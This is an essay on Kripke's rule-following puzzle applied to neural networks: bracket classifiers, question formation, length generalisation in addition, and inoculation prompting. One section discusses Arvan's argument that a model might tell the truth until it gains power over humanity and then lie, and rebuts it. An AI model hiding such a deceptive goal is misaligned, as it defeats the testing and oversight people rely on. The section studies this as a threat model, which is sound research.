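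Sixty-six networks labelled all 1,000 strings True. Only three labelled them all False, but 28, including those three, labelled at least 90% of them False. Another 18 networks formed a cluster that the researchers had not planned for, labelling a string True if it began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one.

The 18 networks cannot have been using the first-bracket test on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong label for half of the False examples. They must have had a better procedure for those strings, which lost its influence on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket test was left over from early in training, and that later training suppressed it only for the kinds of string the network was seeing. Many one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule seem to have gone through a similar phase. All 18 had also trained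 without weight decay, which tends to remove leftover procedures.

These networks roughly return True for properly nested strings, False for strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and an answer that depends on the first bracket for all other strings. This function has the same form as quus, in which an unrelated rule takes over outside the familiar range. Ordinary training produced such a function 18 times, though philosophers usually treat functions of this kind as wild hypotheses about a speaker.

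Li and colleagues take the clusters as support for the view that rule-following in networks is categorical, meaning that a network either has a rule or lacks it. Their counts support this only in part. Of the 270 networks, 66 followed the equal-count rule perfectly, 28 came close to nesting and 18 went by the first bracket. Some of the other 158 were near one of the rules, but others gave a mixture of answers that fits neither.

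Depth strongly affected which rule the networks followed. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks leaned towards it, and only 2% of them clearly favoured the equal-count rule. Three-layer networks varied greatly. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

Weight decay also affected which rule the networks followed, but the effect depended on depth. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay followed the equal-count rule, whereas 18 of the 30 without it based their answers on the first bracket. Weight decay favoured the nesting rule in two-layer networks and the equal-count rule in three-layer networks.

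Chance also affected the results. Changing only the order of the examples, or only the starting weights, could alter the share of strings that a network labelled False by more than 90 percentage points. The researchers also trained some LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Every LSTM labelled more than 60% of the test strings False, and none learned the equal-count rule.

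### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 larger networks that turn an English statement into the matching yes-or-no question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every training example, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

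All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences, but on the new ones they fell into two clusters, one for each rule. They had the same architecture and training settings, and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

The networks came from a procedure that *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) had used to study how the training text affects the outcome. That study trained 50 networks on each mixture of examples, and some of the networks also had to copy statements unchanged. When the networks had no copying task, or copied only statements whose extra clause came at the end ("the dogs that do wait"), none learned the main-clause rule. When the extra clause in the copied statements interrupted the main clause ("my unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), the networks strongly favoured that rule.

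Copied statements can have this effect even though they never show which verb to move in a question. A network that predicts an interrupted sentence word by word has to track which verb goes with which subject, and Qin and colleagues argue that representing the sentence as a tree of clauses is a more efficient way to do this. The network can then use the same structure to form questions. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of copied statement, some networks settled on one rule and some on the other. Others kept switching between the two during training, even though their accuracy on familiar sentences was steady.

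Adding examples of one rule can make a network fail at another rule or help it succeed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained networks to continue sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of the two before it, modulo 127. Each sequence followed one of two such combinations, rule A or rule B. A network trained on 30% of the possible examples of rule B and none of rule A could apply B to new sequences, but adding 5% of the examples of rule A made it fail at B. A network trained on 30% of the examples of rule A and none of rule B failed at A, but adding 50% of the examples of rule B made it succeed at A.

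### The examples and everything else

So the bracket examples determined what a network would do with "())(" only in combination with the architecture, the weight decay, the length of training and the seeds. Anyone who reran the training with the same seeds would get the same network, apart from rounding effects, and so the same label. Researchers use "inductive bias" to mean anything other than the examples that makes a learning system favour one rule over another that fits them equally well.

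The 60 one-layer networks with weight decay all treated the new strings alike, whatever their seeds, like the people in Wittgenstein's example whose training leads them all to take the same step. The three-layer networks learned from the same strings but did not all treat the new ones alike. Whether training makes an output inevitable therefore depends on more than the training examples.

Seeds may matter most where a rule is only just learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports repeated runs of networks trained on parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even. The runs learned an easier version of the rule at nearly the same time, but on a harder version, two of three runs of one type of network learned the rule and the third memorised examples.

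### Does the simplest rule win?

One reply to Kripke was that a speaker follows the simplest rule that fits her answers. For networks this is a testable prediction, and many machine-learning researchers believe something like it. Networks can have enough weights to memorise a set of images with random labels, yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on genuine labels. They could have fitted the genuine labels in countless ways that fail on new images, so something must favour the ways that work. A common suggestion is that training tends to produce simple functions.

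Most people would call equal-count simpler than nesting, because it needs only the final total and not every total along the way, but two-layer networks still tended towards nesting. A defender can reply that what matters is which rule is simpler for a given network to carry out, and that this may differ between one-layer and two-layer networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) offers some support for this reply by arguing that keeping a network's weights small is a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Weight decay keeps weights small, so on this view it would push each network towards whichever rule is simpler for that network to carry out.

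But if simplicity is measured relative to the architecture, "the simplest rule wins" explains much less. A designer can change which rule is simplest by adding a layer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces networks' preference for simple functions partly to another design choice, the fixed function that each unit applies to its total. Such a measure also cannot explain why two networks with the same architecture and examples but different seeds end up with different rules.

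Extra examples of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help either. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the rule and whatever it fails to predict. They find that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training data grow, once better predictions shorten the total description by more than the longer rule lengthens it. In the bracket experiment, both rules predict every label, so more strings of the same kinds would never make the total description shorter with the longer rule than with the simpler one.

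Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Older theorems about simplicity concern the whole set of functions a learner can choose from. If that set has a limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, a learner's accuracy on its training examples is probably close to its accuracy on new ones, however complicated the individual functions are. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the single function that a network ends up with, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects that kind of simplicity with success on new examples.

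They also doubt that a single function has a definite degree of simplicity, because the length of its description depends on the language it is written in. One of their examples is the family of curves y = sin(αx), which looks simple because it has only one adjustable number, α, but has infinite capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

Chen and colleagues supply a case where it is hard to say which of two rules is simpler. Suppose each number in a sequence is the sum of the previous three. Then from the fifth number on, it is also twice the previous number minus the number four places back:

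q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) + q(t−3) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4).

In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, for example, 11 fits both the original rule, which adds the previous three numbers (6 + 3 + 2), and a second rule, which doubles the previous number and subtracts the one four places back (2 × 6 − 1). The second rule uses fewer numbers but reaches further back, so only the original rule can produce the fourth number. The networks learned the second rule easily and had trouble learning the original. When the researchers made errors on the fourth number count 40 times as much, the networks learned the original rule instead.

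We could not predict the result for "())(" even from the older theorems, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Li and colleagues deliberately chose test strings from a different source.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), a Scientific American article, the University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much broader conclusion from the fact that many functions fit the same data. He summarises what he calls a proof, which he directs against alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values.

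Arvan starts from the premise that a large language model might face a practically unlimited number of situations and might have learned any of a practically unlimited number of functions. Researchers can test its outputs or study its internal workings, but all their evidence comes from a tiny fraction of those situations. He then compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. Everything anyone could observe before that moment fits both. He concludes that no research can show which function a model has learned until it is too late, and that safety testing gives only an illusion of progress. In his view, society can make AI behave acceptably only in the way it makes people do so, through police, military and social practices that deter and correct misbehaviour.

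The date has passed, but the argument works as well with a later one. Its first step is correct. The bracket networks scored very well on familiar strings, but those scores didn't show how the networks would handle unfamiliar ones.

But the conclusion is much too strong. Arvan's second function resembles "grue", and it raises a problem about induction because it concerns what a model will do. If a finite record can never support a reliable prediction because some other function also fits it, then nobody can reliably predict anything, including whether a bridge that has stood for a century will stand tomorrow. Arvan's remedy would fail too, because a model that responds to deterrence only until next Tuesday fits the evidence as well as one that always responds to it.

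We also can't work out how likely a network is to learn a particular function by counting the functions that fit. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, ways to label the 1,000 test strings, and all of them are consistent with the training examples. If training were equally likely to produce any of these labelings, it would be very unlikely for even two of the 270 networks to agree on every string, but 66 of them did.

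### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

Arvan's argument covers evidence from inside a network as well as its outputs. Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict which rule each network would apply to the unfamiliar kinds of strings by examining its attention heads while it processed the familiar kinds.

A network gives its label at a marker after the last bracket. At that point, each head divides its attention among all the positions in the string. In "()))", the running total is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third and fourth positions break the nesting condition. Some heads gave all such positions more attention than any of the others, or gave them all less. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. One might guess that a network with such a head will apply the nesting rule, although either rule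 gives the correct label on strings like those in training.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings False, as predicted. About a third of the networks that labelled most of these strings False had no such head, so the method did not identify them.

The researchers also checked their predictions on networks they had set aside. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

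| Information used | Configurations already seen | Configuration not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks are available for comparison, the training settings are the best predictor of how a network will treat unfamiliar inputs. When the combination of depth and weight decay is new, the settings are almost useless, but the network's attention patterns on familiar inputs still help. This is direct evidence against Arvan's claim that observations on familiar inputs cannot support predictions about unfamiliar ones.

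The result for the question-forming networks is weaker. The researchers looked for a head that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention just before the question began, and found one in 59 of the 79 networks. Of those 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. But the published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks did, so finding the head improves the prediction only modestly.

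These successes also depended on Li and colleagues knowing the candidate rules in advance and having many networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they could check. Arvan's example is much harder, because nobody has a collection of models that have already gained power over humanity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports some evidence from larger models that internal signals can predict whether a model will become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalisation with current methods as a significant challenge.

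### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule because the network uses them to apply it. They used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, then compared the network's labels before and after the change.

The effect of flattening the attention depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to positions that break the nesting condition. Networks with these heads labelled fewer of the unfamiliar strings False after the ablation, as expected if the heads helped apply the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads attend to the offending positions only if the running total ends below zero, and otherwise attend to the rest. Networks whose heads did this on the unfamiliar strings labelled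 *more* of them False after the ablation, so these heads were a sign of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it.

Sign-matching heads were also by far the more common type. Among the networks with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads and 9% had only violation-detecting heads. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of them did change their behaviour on unfamiliar strings and consistently favoured the offending positions. In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference.

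*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, proposes that an interpretation that identifies a real mechanism should predict behaviour on new kinds of input. This requirement is reasonable, but the sign-matching heads show that an interpretation can meet it without describing the real mechanism. Li and colleagues accept this, and compare their method to studies that link red hair with tolerance of painkillers. A doctor can use that link even if hair colour has no effect on pain.

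The method also does not establish which label is correct. Li and colleagues count False as the accurate answer for "())(" only because they chose to score the networks by the nesting rule. Millikan's appeal to what a mechanism was selected for would not obviously support their choice. Detecting surplus closing brackets helped to reduce the loss in a network that came to do so, because many strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets contain a surplus, and comparing totals likewise helped in a network that came to do that. On her account the two networks might have acquired different purposes from the same examples, in which case False would be correct for the network that detects a surplus and a mistake for the one that compares totals.

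## Addition with longer numbers than those seen in training

Kripke's sceptic relies on the fact that the woman has never added a number as large as 57. An experimenter can put a network in a similar position by training it on short sums and then giving it longer ones. Researchers call success on the longer sums "length generalisation", which *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) defines as a transformer's ability to perform a task on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Addition suits the test because the school method is the same for numbers of any length.

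### Small models past their training lengths

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several small language models on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on new sums. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the results for four models that received the numbers as ordinary text.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | At training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
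|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Lucie-7B got only about 14% of sums right at 32 digits, far fewer than if its errors were random slips at the same rate in every column. A model that slipped that way and got 98.6% of sums right at lengths up to 30 digits would still get well over 90% right at 32 digits.

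Small transformers can fail to add numbers of a length missing from their training, even when they have trained on longer numbers. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which models trained on sums of up to seven digits failed at eight, and models trained on one and three digits failed at two.

Barman and colleagues made the drop in accuracy start at longer numbers by labelling each input digit with its column, so that units line up with units and tens with tens. With these labels, Qwen3-0.6B got 92% of answers right at its training lengths, 73% at one or two digits longer and 34% at three or four digits longer. The labels contain no instructions for carrying, so Barman and colleagues treat them as an inductive bias.

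Just before a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B gave its answer, a simple classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state only 13% of the time, barely better than guessing. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised this to 85%, but the model's accuracy still fell from 98% at its training lengths to 0.1% at three or four digits longer.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

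These models had only examples to learn from. Barman and colleagues also gave larger models an explicit method, which uses two numbers A and B, a carry C and a string of output digits O. At each step, the model adds the last digits of A and B and the carry. It writes the last digit of the result at the front of O, keeps the new carry in C, and removes the last digits of A and B. It then applies the same rule to the new values, and stops when A and B are both 0. For 95 + 17 the values are:

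| A | B | C | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The remaining carry goes at the front, which gives 112.

With this rule in the prompt, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. The rule still helped Qwen3-32B at 35 digits, where it got 26% right when it answered directly and 14% when it chose its own steps. The other models nearly always did better without the rule.

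Most of the correct answers didn't come from following the rule. The models were instructed to write down all four values at every step, but only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record. (An appendix to the paper appears to report no correct records at all, so the exact number is doubtful.) Across 1,000 sums, Qwen3-32B removed the right digits from A and B in more than 99.9% of steps. But its new carry was right in only 49% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same value, and the digit it added to O was right in only 14%. For 55900 + 40560, it put a 0 at the front of O at every step, and its final values would have given 100000, but it still gave the correct answer, 96460.

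### The strongest current models

These models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and their developers have published the weights. Barman and colleagues turned off the feature that lets Qwen3 models reason at length before answering.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of up to 100 digits. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum. When it went wrong, it had either not used the program or miscopied the result.

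Newer models do much better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave 20 sums at each of five lengths to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, with their reasoning set to high and apparently without tools. All three models got every sum of 10, 30 and 100 digits right.

| Model | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
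| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Most of Gemini's failures were replies that reached the length limit. GPT and Claude finished all their replies, and their wrong totals had between one and 637 incorrect digits. For the best models, then, addition becomes unreliable at hundreds of digits rather than tens.

### How models add

Earlier research on how models work internally suggests why a method might work for short sums and fail for long ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a "bag of heuristics" after studying four models on numbers small enough to be single tokens. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. They classified 91% of these units by the pattern of numbers that activates them.

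The researchers' main example is 226 − 68. One unit is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single unit picks out 158, but together they give it the highest score. When the researchers switched off the units for one pattern, the model lost more accuracy on problems with that pattern than on others. In a model whose training they could follow, these heuristics developed gradually and were the main source of its accuracy from early on.

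Longer numbers are also difficult because a model writes its answer from left to right, while the school method works from right to left, so the model has to choose the first digit before it has worked out the carries. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models rely on a heuristic of looking one column ahead. To choose a digit, they add the two digits in its column, and add 1 if the two digits in the next column to the right sum to 10 or more.

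The heuristic gives the right answer to Kripke's sum, 68 + 57. The hundreds column is empty, but 6 + 5 in the tens column is more than 10, so the first digit is 1. The tens add up to 11, and because 8 + 7 is also more than 10, a carried 1 makes 12, so the second digit is 2. The last digit of 8 + 7 is 5, so the answer is 125.

Now put 34 in front of the 68 and 25 in front of the 57, to make 3468 + 2557.

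| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the column | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| Carry in the school method | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| School answer | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Carry from looking one column ahead | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heuristic's answer | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The hundreds digits sum to 9, so the heuristic carries nothing into the thousands. But a carry from the tens column brings the hundreds total to 10. The correct answer is 6025, and the heuristic gives 5025.

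Longer numbers contain more columns where this can happen. If the digits are random, a system that applied the heuristic perfectly would be right on every one-digit sum, 96% of two-digit sums, 83% of five-digit sums and 19% of 35-digit sums. A system that used the school method but made random mistakes would also get worse as the numbers got longer. If it got 90% of five-digit sums right, it would get about 0.9^7, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B's decline from 90% to 39% doesn't by itself show which kind of system the model resembles.

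*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 97% to 100% on sums where a carry runs through every column, but only 66% to 74% on sums whose digits suggest a long run of carries without producing one. Random slips in carrying would lower accuracy most on the sums with the most carries, so these errors seem to come from how the digits look.

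In 2025, Yan and colleagues proposed a different kind of diagnostic to test whether models grasp the rule of addition or only get familiar sums right. *Addition in Four Movements* describes findings of this kind, in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Quaddition, like addition, gives the same result in either order, so a model whose answer changes with the order is computing neither function.

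*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned a general method of addition. But the design of transformers doesn't rule out the school method, since *Addition in Four Movements* also mentions a two-layer transformer that learned to sum columns and manage carries.

### A different rule or a slip?

A tired person adding two 35-digit numbers by hand may well make a mistake, but we would still say that she knows how to add. Linguists and philosophers use "competence" for what a person knows how to do and "performance" for what she does on a particular occasion.

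*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, points out that schools make similar allowances. A nine-year-old passes if she can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly, which OpenAI's o1-mini could also do. The model got 69% of products of six-digit and eight-digit numbers right, which seems too low for a system that can multiply, but nobody sets a nine-year-old such problems. Teachers also ask her to show her working, and they may overlook a slip if she used the right method.

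Qwen3-32B's written working was usually wrong even when its answer was right. The tired adult, by contrast, still shows the right method in her working when she gets the answer wrong. As the post notes, a model's working is also output, and it may not show how the model reached its answer.

An observer can partly separate competence from performance without assuming that the model is supposed to add. If he enters the same sum a hundred times and gets 6025 95 times and other numbers the rest of the time, he can say that something random is affecting the output, whatever the correct answer is. But if he gets 5025 every time, he can't determine by repeating the sum whether the model is adding with a faulty way of carrying or correctly applying a rule that looks one column ahead.

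Bie and colleagues found error patterns that look like slips. They attributed 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to the model either shifting one number sideways before adding or mishandling a carry in a column that totalled 9 or 10. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits each. In several models, the carrying errors were spread roughly as if each column totalling 9 or 10 had the same independent chance of error, p. A sum with n such columns then comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n.

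This supports the view that the models were adding badly, but it doesn't prove it. The answer 5025 would count as one of these carrying errors, even though the one-column heuristic always produces it. Bie and colleagues looked for randomness across many different sums without repeating any, so a fixed rule that fails on certain digits could produce a similar spread of errors.

Regular errors don't settle which rule a model is following either. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how far models could count before they became unreliable. Beyond that point, 32 of gemini-3.7-flash's 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. A sceptic could define a deviant way of counting that drops a hundred above a certain size. Most people would say that the model had lost a hundred in its reasoning, because they know it was supposed to count. Kripke's objection from errors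 therefore still applies, because identifying a systematic mistake, unlike detecting noise, requires a standard of correctness.

A model may also have no general rule for addition, and its answers may follow no procedure simpler than the network's whole calculation. This seems the best description of the small fine-tuned models, which failed on numbers only a digit or two longer than those in training. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in 100 sums of up to 1,000 digits, and seems much better described as adding with occasional slips. That description takes addition as the standard, as the engineer did when she judged her first network wrong.

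### Abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues think that two abilities are missing from any account on which use alone fixes meaning. One is abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables. They gave models a problem about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and asked for a general formula. The answer is

f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d.

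The models then had to apply their formula to a problem with the same structure but a different setting and different quantities. Qwen3-32B produced a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. Producing a formula and applying it reliably are evidently different abilities, although much of this second test is hard arithmetic.

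The other ability is recursion, in which a procedure applies again to its own result. A standard recursive definition of addition needs only two lines. If s(b) is the next whole number after b, then

a + 0 = a;

a + s(b) = s(a + b).

Two rules define addition for every pair of whole numbers. They are a + 0 = a and a + s(b) = s(a + b), where s(n) is the number after n. For example, 5 + 2 = s(5 + 1) = s(s(5 + 0)) = 7. Barman and colleagues argue that abstraction and recursion let a learner acquire concepts that apply beyond the finite data they were learned from.

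Kripke's sceptic can give the definition a deviant reading, as he did with "carry". Perhaps "s", as the speaker has always used it, stands for a function that gives the next number for anything below 124 and 5 for everything else. Her past sums used only numbers below 57, so they never exceeded 112, and this reading fits them all. But it makes 68 + 57 equal to s(124), which is 5. Both lines of the definition are still true on this reading, because the deviance is in the meaning of "s".

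Barman and colleagues partly accept this. They trained small networks to write out each step of a procedure, which let the networks apply it correctly over a wider range. Even so, they say that finite records of a procedure do not settle how it continues beyond them. Their case for abstraction and recursion is practical, and it is a good guide to testing models, but the sceptic can still ask about "s" what he asked about "plus".

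For his own system, Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to do school arithmetic one step at a time. An ordinary program shows the model three cells, such as a carry and the two digits in a column. The model outputs the result, and the program writes it down and moves to the next column. For addition, the carry cell is blank or 1 and each digit cell is blank or a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible combinations, or views. Mohsenvand proved that the model's steps are correct on inputs of every length if and only if they are correct on a finite list of views. He then checked all 2,446 views that the system uses across its procedures, and the model was correct on every one.

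A second theorem shows why ordinary tests can't give the same guarantee for models that can take their own earlier steps as input, as models do when they reason in text. For any finite set of tests, some possible model of this kind passes them all and then fails on a longer run. This resembles quus, though it concerns what a model will do rather than what its signs mean. In Mohsenvand's system, the model supplies the finite table and the ordinary program supplies the instruction to carry on to the next column. The proof assumes that the program presents the right views and that the school method computes addition, so it guarantees that the model will go on in the same way, given an agreed account of what the same way is.

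### Rules with symmetry

*Filter Equivariant Functions* tries to say mathematically which extensions of a finite set of examples count as rule-like. The general definition behind the earlier example of reversing a list uses a filter, which keeps the items in a list that pass some test φ and removes the rest. A function f from lists to lists is filter equivariant if, for every test φ and every list x,

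filter φ (f(x)) = f(filter φ (x)).

This condition can fix a function's output for a long list from its outputs for shorter ones. Suppose that f is filter equivariant, and that

f[2, 1, 2] = [1, 2, 2];

f[3, 2, 2] = [2, 2, 3];

f[3, 1] = [1, 3].

Removing the 3 from f[3, 2, 1, 2] must leave [1, 2, 2], removing the 1 must leave [2, 2, 3], and removing the 2s must leave [1, 3], so the answer must be [1, 2, 2, 3]. If the function also depends only on how the items are arranged, not on what they are, a single example is enough to determine it. If such a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must reverse every list.

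Recursion narrows down the rule less than the symmetries do. Reversing and sorting both leave a one-item list unchanged. They differ only in the step that handles a further item, and the definition has to supply that step separately. The paper admits that a sceptic could raise the same doubts about the symmetries, and claims to make only a special case precise.

That special case also excludes Kripke's example, 68 + 57 = 125. A filter-equivariant function outputs only items that appear in its input. The sum contains a 1 and a 2, which appear in neither 68 nor 57, so addition of digits is not filter equivariant.

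### Rules with a missing entry

A common explanation for networks' failures on unfamiliar inputs is that they can only interpolate, treating a new case like the most similar training examples. Gray (2026) tested this in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* with a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each time step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours hold an odd number of 1s in total, and 0 otherwise. Gray trained small transformers to predict several steps ahead, but removed the outputs for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training signal wherever that pattern occurred.

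Changing any one cell in a pattern changes the output, so the patterns most like the missing one all have the opposite output, and interpolating from them gives the wrong answer. The network still receives indirect evidence about the missing pattern, because a wrong prediction for it leads to wrong predictions at later steps, where the training signal still applies.

Some networks recovered the missing entry, depending on the seed. In the first runs, 8 of 80 succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 did. A rule that uses five cells instead of three leaves more patterns visible, and all ten networks learned its missing entries. When networks had to predict only one step ahead, none of ten learned them.

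These networks did more than rely on similarity to their examples, but they did not face the sceptic's problem. Gray checked that two time steps of data fix the missing entry uniquely if the same rule applies throughout. The woman's past sums, by contrast, do not rule out quus. Gray also accepts that transformers fail at length generalisation, and attributes the failure to causes specific to length, such as how a network represents positions. The gains from labelling digits by column fit that explanation, although Qwen3-0.6B still got about two-thirds of the longest sums wrong with the labels.

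## The same answers under different instructions: what fine-tuning examples teach

The 270 bracket networks started from random weights, so no earlier learning could affect how they generalised. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of human writing before developers fine-tune it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed how much this earlier learning can matter by fine-tuning models on identical answers and changing only the instruction that came before them.

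### Spanish in capital letters

The researchers took short school maths problems in English and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers, then gave it 100 general requests from a different collection. It answered those in Spanish and in capitals too.

They then repeated the training with the same problems and answers, but put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. A system prompt is an instruction at the start of a conversation that tells a model how to behave. After training, the model answered in English when the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was instead "You always capitalize your responses", the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

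The training answers contained no English in capitals and no Spanish in ordinary lettering, so each model ended up with a combination that appeared in none of its examples. The answers were consistent with both lessons and with others, such as writing in Spanish capitals only for maths.

In GPT-4.1 the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. The separation was cleaner in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with published weights. The table shows Qwen's replies when its system prompt contained only an instruction to be helpful and concise.

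| System prompt during training | Replies in English capitals | Replies in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The model in the first row had learned both habits together. The second row's result depended on the wording of the test, since English capitals fell to 35% without the request to be concise.

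An instruction can also affect what a model learns from a mixture of examples. After training on maths answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 answered new requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French. When they instead put the matching instruction before only the French answers, it reliably answered in Spanish.

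### Why the instruction changes the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making a habit easier to predict. Training changes a model most where its predictions were worst, so if the instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish, the Spanish answers do little to change its general behaviour.

A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model has only to choose between Spanish and English, and let p be the probability it gives to Spanish. When the training answer is in Spanish,

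loss = −log p;

push on the model's score for Spanish = 1 − p.

Suppose p is 0.001 after a maths problem in English, but 0.95 when the Spanish instruction comes first. The instruction reduces the loss from 6.9 to 0.05 and the push from 0.999 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain improbable and training still pushes the model hard towards them.

The researchers found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B by tracking its probabilities for one-word answers during training. With the Spanish instruction, the probability of English answers in capitals, such as "WATER", rose almost to 1, while the probability of ordinary Spanish answers, such as "Agua", soon levelled off. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also cites Wichers and colleagues, who found that an instruction tends to work better the more strongly it brings out the habit before fine-tuning.

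Tan and colleagues also tried an instruction whose words don't ordinarily have anything to do with the habit. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on more German answers and tested it with "You are Bob". If the new answers had come with "You are a helpful assistant", the model answered the test in German. If they had come with "You are Alice" or "You always speak German", it still answered in Spanish. Without the first stage, fine-tuning with "You are Alice" did not prevent German answers after "You are Bob".

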